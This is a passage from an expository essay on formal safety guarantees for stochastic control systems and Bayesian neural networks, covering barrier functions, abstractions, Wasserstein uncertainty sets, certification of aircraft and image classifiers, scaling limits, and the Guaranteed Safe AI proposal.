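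Barrier functions and abstractions differ in how much they overestimate the risk. A barrier function's β has to cover the worst safe state, even if the system hardly ever goes there. Laurenti and Lahijanian illustrate the difference with a point that starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and moves at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step. The true probability that it stays between −1 and 1 for ten steps is 0.9884. The best polynomial barrier proved only 0.8386, and raising its degree from 12 to 16 didn't help. An abstraction proved 0.751 with cells 0.1 wide and 0.975 with cells 0.02 wide. The paper proves that an abstraction's bound approaches the true value as the cells shrink, and that barrier functions of this kind have no such guarantee in general. But a barrier function requires solving only one optimisation problem, while an abstraction requires one for every cell at every step,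 and the number of cells grows very fast with the number of dimensions.

Laurenti and Lahijanian ask whether one method could combine the strengths of the two. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, move toward this. They follow the backward recursion without dividing the states into cells, using a separate polynomial for each number of steps left. Each step has its own error allowance, so one bad step does not set β for all the others. Their method can search for the controller and the certificate together. It assumes that the noise distribution is known and that the system's equations are polynomials, though they expect it to extend to other equations.

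### A proof about the model

All of these calculations take the probabilities of the next state as given. For a BNN, those probabilities come from the posterior, and Wicker and colleagues state that their results are valid only for "a specific BNN posterior". *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* defines p(w|D) as the exact posterior, then says that, for simplicity, it will use the same symbol for whatever HMC or variational inference produces. Its theorems therefore describe the approximation, but a reader who misses the change in notation could easily take them to describe the exact posterior.

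The difference can be large. In the one-weight example, suppose the posterior's true standard deviation is 0.4, but an approximate method reports 0.2. The safe weights are the same, but their true probability is about 0.685, not 0.952. A verifier given the wrong standard deviation would certify a bound close to 0.952. Its proof would be valid for that input, so checking the proof would not reveal the mistake.

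Wicker and colleagues observed something similar in an easier obstacle layout. For policies from reinforcement learning, the average certified bound was 0.399 with variational inference and 0.212 with HMC. The variational model's uncertainty was five to ten times lower, and they note that variational inference is known to underestimate uncertainty. The higher bound therefore probably comes largely from overconfidence, although the two policies also differed. For policies from the backward pass, the two bounds were similar (0.762 against 0.789). Anyone who compares certificates without checking the posteriors could prefer the more overconfident model.

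A related problem is that the prior has the most influence where data are scarce, because the posterior stays close to it there. An engineer may well need the guarantee most in those situations, and there are few data to check it against.

Another assumption in the reach-avoid calculation seems to me at least as serious. Wicker and colleagues redraw the network's weights at every step, which they describe as common practice, but a real vehicle has the same mass and tyres throughout its journey. Suppose half of the networks predict that the vehicle drifts 1 cm to the left at each step and the other half predict that it drifts 1 cm to the right. If the weights change at every step, the drifts mostly cancel, and after 100 steps the vehicle is typically about 10 cm off course. If one network is right throughout, the vehicle is a metre off course. With walls half a metre away on both sides, the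 calculation with redrawn weights gives almost no chance of a crash, when a crash is certain if either kind of network is right throughout. Redrawing can also overestimate the risk. If 10% of the networks predict a crash at every step and the rest predict none, the probability of ten safe steps is 0.35 with redrawn weights and 0.9 with fixed weights.

### Guarantees for a whole set of distributions

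Laurenti and Lahijanian consider only randomness whose distribution is known. They say that uncertainty about the noise distribution or the system's equations remains an open question, especially when the noise is not simply added to the next state.

Laurenti and his co-authors' partial answer is to prove the guarantee for every distribution within a set distance of the estimate. *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (Gracia, Boskos and colleagues, 2022) uses the Wasserstein distance, which comes from optimal transport, the newer mathematics Laurenti was hopeful about in the seminar abstract. If we think of a distribution as a heap of sand, the simplest version of this distance is the least average distance we would have to carry the sand to turn one heap into another. Moving all of the sand by 0.1 gives an average distance of 0.1,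 and so does moving 1% of it by 10. A set of radius 0.1 therefore includes distributions with a small constant bias as well as distributions with rare but very large gusts.

Gracia and colleagues build a finite abstraction from the estimated noise distribution. They then imagine an opponent who can move probability from good cells to bad ones at every step, up to a limit set by the radius ε. The controller picks the action with the best reach-avoid probability against this opponent. They show that finding the opponent's best move is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The resulting bound holds for every noise distribution in the set, so the engineer does not have to know which is the true one.

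The engineer has to know that the true distribution is in the set. If ε comes from measured data, the engineer knows this only with some confidence, so the final guarantee is partly statistical even though the rest of the calculation is exact. If ε has to cover future changes in the environment, it depends on someone's judgement of how large those changes will be. A larger ε is easier to justify but lowers the guarantee. In the one-weight example, a set of radius 0.2 around the estimated posterior would include the posterior with standard deviation 0.4, so no guarantee for the whole set could exceed 0.685.

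Gracia and colleagues use their sets to describe the noise, not the weights, and they assume that the system's equations are known exactly. The noise must be added to the next state, with the same distribution at every step and no dependence on earlier steps, and the controller must choose from a finite list of modes. So the method would not correct an overconfident BNN. Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025), in *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*, also allow for uncertainty about the distribution of the starting state. They compute sets that provably contain every distribution the system could have at later times, even over an infinite horizon, but they too assume additive noise.

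## How large a system can be certified, and what does that mean for AI safety?

The BNN in the Zigzag benchmark had a single hidden layer of 50 neurons. In 2020, Wicker and colleagues reported that weight boxes could certify BNNs with millions of weights in a few minutes, which would be enough for fairly large image classifiers. Later experiments, and a correction to the code behind that claim, suggest that the limit is much lower.

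### Aircraft collision avoidance

The 2023 preprint of *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* reports the most thorough test, on a system that warns a pilot about another aircraft. The system uses the geometry of the encounter to give one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Wicker and colleagues trained 40 BNNs, each with one hidden layer of 125 neurons, for different groups of encounters. They divided the whole input space into about 1.8 million regions and computed upper and lower bounds on probabilistic robustness for each.

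This network has only four inputs, so the regions can cover every encounter the system might face. In image benchmarks, verification covers only the neighbourhoods of a few hundred test pictures.

A region counted as safe if the bounds proved that more than 98% of the posterior gives the right advisory everywhere in it, and as unsafe if they proved that less than 5% does. About 74% of the regions came out safe, 21% unsafe and 6% undecided. The computation took 61 hours on parallel processors.

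The system's accuracy was 92%, and the preprint concludes that roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust. That figure is 92 minus 74, so it counts all the undecided regions as not robust, though some may be. If all the wrong decisions fall in unsafe regions, the share proven to be correct but not robust is nearer 13%. "Unsafe" also sounds worse than it is, because even a weak left turn in place of a strong one counts as wrong.

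The breakdown by advisory is probably more useful to an engineer than the totals. Where the correct advisory was a strong turn, only slightly more than half of the regions were safe and about a third were unsafe. For the other three advisories, nearly 80% were safe. The 92% accuracy figure doesn't show this difference. Wicker and colleagues suspect the training data contained fewer strong turns, which would suggest collecting more examples of them.

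### The reported bounds do not fit the reported settings

The preprint says that it used five weight boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of a sampled weight vector. An interval of that size holds at most 98.8% of one weight's probability. With 1,000 independent weights, a box holds at most 0.98758 to the power of 1,000, or about four millionths. A network with four inputs, 125 hidden neurons and five outputs has 1,255 weights, so five boxes together hold less than one millionth of the posterior. (The preprint puts the number of weights at around 5,000, which would make the share far smaller still.)

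Under the preprint's own formula, then, no region could have a lower bound above 0.98. No region could have an upper bound below 0.05 either, because the unsafe boxes would have to hold more than 95% of the posterior. The same problem affects its image results, where the networks have 100,000 weights or more.

Wider boxes could produce such bounds if the verifier could prove them safe. A single box centred on the mean would hold 98% of the posterior if it extended about 4.3 standard deviations on either side, but the preprint doesn't report using boxes that wide. The published version leaves out the table of 1.8 million regions without explanation. For a network of the same size, it reports an average lower bound of about 0.8 from a single box with a suitable margin, which is possible if the margin is at least 3.75 standard deviations.

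The error that Batten and colleagues found in the 2020 paper's code makes bounds too high. The code merged the intervals for each weight across all the boxes and then multiplied the probabilities of the merged intervals, when it should have added up the probabilities of the boxes. Suppose there are two weights, and the verifier has proved that the box where both are between 0 and 1 is safe, and so is the box where both are between 1 and 2. The code would count the whole square from 0 to 2, including the two regions where one weight is below 1 and the other is above 1, which the verifier never checked.

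This error may not explain the collision-avoidance results, because Batten and colleagues examined only the 2020 code and the 2023 preprint links to a separate repository. The discrepancy remains unexplained, so the reported 74%, 21% and 6% are not yet dependable certificates.

### Why more neurons make it so much harder

According to the preprint, its main limitation is the need to divide the space of weights, and both the computation required and the looseness of the bounds grow quadratically with the number of neurons in successive layers. Two layers of 100 neurons have 10,000 weights between them, and two layers of 200 have 40,000. Quadratic growth is an underestimate for boxes of a fixed width, because the number of boxes required grows exponentially.

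Widening the boxes can keep most of the posterior inside them, even for large networks. To hold 98% of it, a box needs to extend about 4.3 standard deviations for a thousand weights and only about 5.6 for a million. But a wider box also contains other weight values, which make certification harder.

Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 independent terms, each with a standard deviation of 1 because its weight is uncertain. The sum typically varies by only about 32 (the square root of 1,000), because most of the deviations cancel. But a box that extends 4.3 standard deviations in each direction includes the case where every weight is at its worst extreme, which shifts the sum by 4,300. The posterior gives this case practically no probability, but a proof about the box has to cover it. Even a perfect verifier would have to reject the box if those extreme weights were unsafe.

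*BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by bounding the neurons' values instead of the weights, using dynamic programming to work through the network layer by layer. In the example, the method would handle one uncertain sum instead of a box with a thousand sides. According to *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, this gives more precise bounds but covers only decision robustness. Probabilistic robustness also depends on whether the same networks fail at different inputs, and a separate bound on the average at each input doesn't contain that information.

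### Tighter boxes

The best evidence of what weight boxes can certify comes from Batten and colleagues, who compared fixed and gradient-guided boxes using the corrected code. The table shows some of their networks for MNIST digits. Each percentage is the certified lower bound averaged over test images, and the weight counts are calculated from the layer sizes.

| Hidden layers | Weights (approx.) | ε | Fixed boxes | Gradient-guided boxes |
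|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 128 neurons | 102,000 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 58.4% |
| One of 512 neurons | 407,000 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 37.3% |
| Two of 50 neurons | 42,000 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 71.8% |
| Two of 512 neurons | 670,000 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| Two of 1,024 neurons | 1.9 million | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last row is the network with "millions" of weights from the 2020 paper. No method certified anything for it, even at a very small ε. The bounds for the 670,000-weight network are above zero partly because it is one of the 2020 networks with very narrow posteriors.

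The bound for a typical image may also be far from the 58% average. Batten and colleagues examined a network with 256 neurons, where the average was about 51%. For 89% of the correctly classified images, the certified probability was either nearly perfect (above 99.9%) or nearly useless (below 0.1%). For one image from CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs, stretching the boxes along the gradient raised the bound from 36.5% to 97.8%.

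For CIFAR10 as a whole, the average rose from 22% to 35.6%. But ε was zero in that test, so the certificate covers only the unaltered photographs. The convolutional layers had fixed weights, and only the last three layers were Bayesian.

Batten and colleagues say their methods remain extremely sensitive to the number of weights. In a larger network, one big box is more useful than many small ones, but the verifier's bounds are also looser, so it is less likely to prove a big box safe. They expect tighter verifiers to help with both problems.

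### What robust training costs

Another way to get certificates is to train a network that is easy to certify, as the traffic-sign experiments show. The 2023 preprint used a convolutional BNN with 471,000 weights to distinguish construction-work signs from 50 km/h speed-limit signs. With standard training, the network was 98% accurate, but the algorithm could not certify robustness or uncertainty for any tested image.

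Wicker and colleagues then switched to robust training, which uses bound propagation to work out how badly the network could do if someone altered each picture slightly, and favours weights that perform well even in the worst case. The algorithm could now certify about 54% of 250 images against any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. But accuracy fell to about 72%, when guessing between the two signs would get about half of them right. In their preprint, Wicker and colleagues say that this is too low for deployment.

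It also certified that the BNN stays uncertain about unfamiliar pictures. Neither class could exceed a probability of 0.55 anywhere near 398 of 400 images of random noise, eight of ten nonsense signs and nine of ten foreign ones. These are the right answers for a system that ought to ask for help when it sees something new. But a network that struggles with real signs may find it easier to be uncertain about everything, so the result would mean more if the network were also accurate. (The image certificates rest on the same unexplained box settings as the aircraft ones.)

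The published version has a different experiment, with three classes of sign, in which robust training gave 96% accuracy and the algorithm found useful guarantees up to ε = 0.001. Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 steps, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest possible change is about 0.004. A guarantee for 0.001 therefore covers no other image that such a file could store. It protects against tiny numerical errors, but not against someone putting a sticker on a sign.

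Neither experiment produced a traffic-sign classifier with both high accuracy and a certificate against changes that a camera would record. The two experiments used different signs and networks, so they don't show exactly how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in certified robustness.

Larger images are also harder to certify. The published version also reports tests on a four-layer network that classifies chest X-rays for pneumonia. The bounds on its decisions were useful at 128 × 128 pixels but not at 224 × 224, a standard size in image recognition. The larger image has about three times as many pixels for an attacker to change, and the errors from bound propagation build up across all of them. Even so, the 128 × 128 result is real progress, since those images have 16,384 pixels and MNIST images have 784, and it required robust training.

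### Counting cells

Methods that divide a system's states into cells also scale poorly with the number of dimensions, regardless of the number of weights. With 50 cells per dimension, a three-dimensional system has 125,000 cells and a six-dimensional system has 15.6 billion. A drone's position and velocity alone take up six dimensions, and describing its tilt requires more.

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, reduce the computation needed for a good abstraction. Both have worked with Laurenti, though he did not co-write this paper. An abstraction that records only a range of probabilities for each cell loses useful information. In one of their examples, one-fifth of the possible disturbances always push the system into one of two neighbouring cells. Neither cell is certain to receive any of that probability, so the lower end of each range is zero. A worst-case calculation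 can then give both cells a probability of zero, which is impossible in the real system.

Their alternative assigns a probability of 0.2 to entering this pair of cells and lets an imagined opponent choose which of the two the system enters. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells, this always gives guarantees at least as tight as the usual ranges do. It is also simpler to compute, because the opponent picks the worst cell in each group and the algorithm does not have to solve a linear program for every cell and action.

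Tighter guarantees may also allow larger cells. If 25 cells per dimension were enough instead of 50, a six-dimensional system would need 244 million cells, 64 times fewer. But every extra dimension would still multiply the total by 25.

### General-purpose AI

The largest network with a certified bound above zero in Batten and colleagues' comparison has about 670,000 weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 language model had 175 billion in 2020, over 250,000 times as many. GPT-3 was also an ordinary network, not a Bayesian one, so someone would have to approximate a posterior over all its weights before using any of the BNN methods.

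Faster computers and better algorithms might narrow that gap, but they would not supply a specification. In all of the BNN experiments, the safe set S is a few linear inequalities, such as "the score for this class is higher than the score for every other class". A language model's output is a score for each possible next word. One could try to prove that a particular word never gets the highest score, but whether a reply helps someone build a weapon depends on hundreds of words together and on what the reader already knows. The input set is just as hard to specify, because the ways of asking for such help don't form a box of numbers, as the pictures within ε of a given picture do.

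Some AI safety researchers nevertheless want proofs about very capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The reach-avoid calculation for a simulated vehicle has the same three parts on a small scale. The BNN that predicts the vehicle's motion is the world model, the goal and obstacles form the specification, and the backward pass is the verifier.

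Alessandro Abate, one of Laurenti's co-authors on the reach-avoid work, co-wrote that paper, but Laurenti did not. Laurenti's hope for AI that is "provably safe and beneficial" sounds similar but does not show that he endorses the programme.

The world model is an obvious weak point. To prove that an AI system's answers to chemistry questions do no harm, one would need a model of the people who read them, including their intentions and equipment. Nobody has such a model, and a proof based on a bad one could be valid but worthless, like a certificate computed from an overconfident posterior.

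A supporter could reply that the framework doesn't require a model of everything. Suppose a company asks a very capable AI to design a controller for a chemical plant, and installs the controller only if a verifier proves it safe against a model of the plant. The company then doesn't have to verify the AI, however many weights it has. The plant model can be inexact, as long as it allows for a wide enough range of behaviour. This is the idea behind guarantees for a whole set of distributions.

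This is a good reply for jobs where engineers already know the physics and can write down what counts as an accident. It replaces an impossible verification problem with one about a much smaller system, although a plant with dozens of interacting temperatures and pressures would still be far too large to divide into cells. The reply is much less convincing for an AI that talks directly to the public, because its answers are the product and they can be verified only against a model of people.
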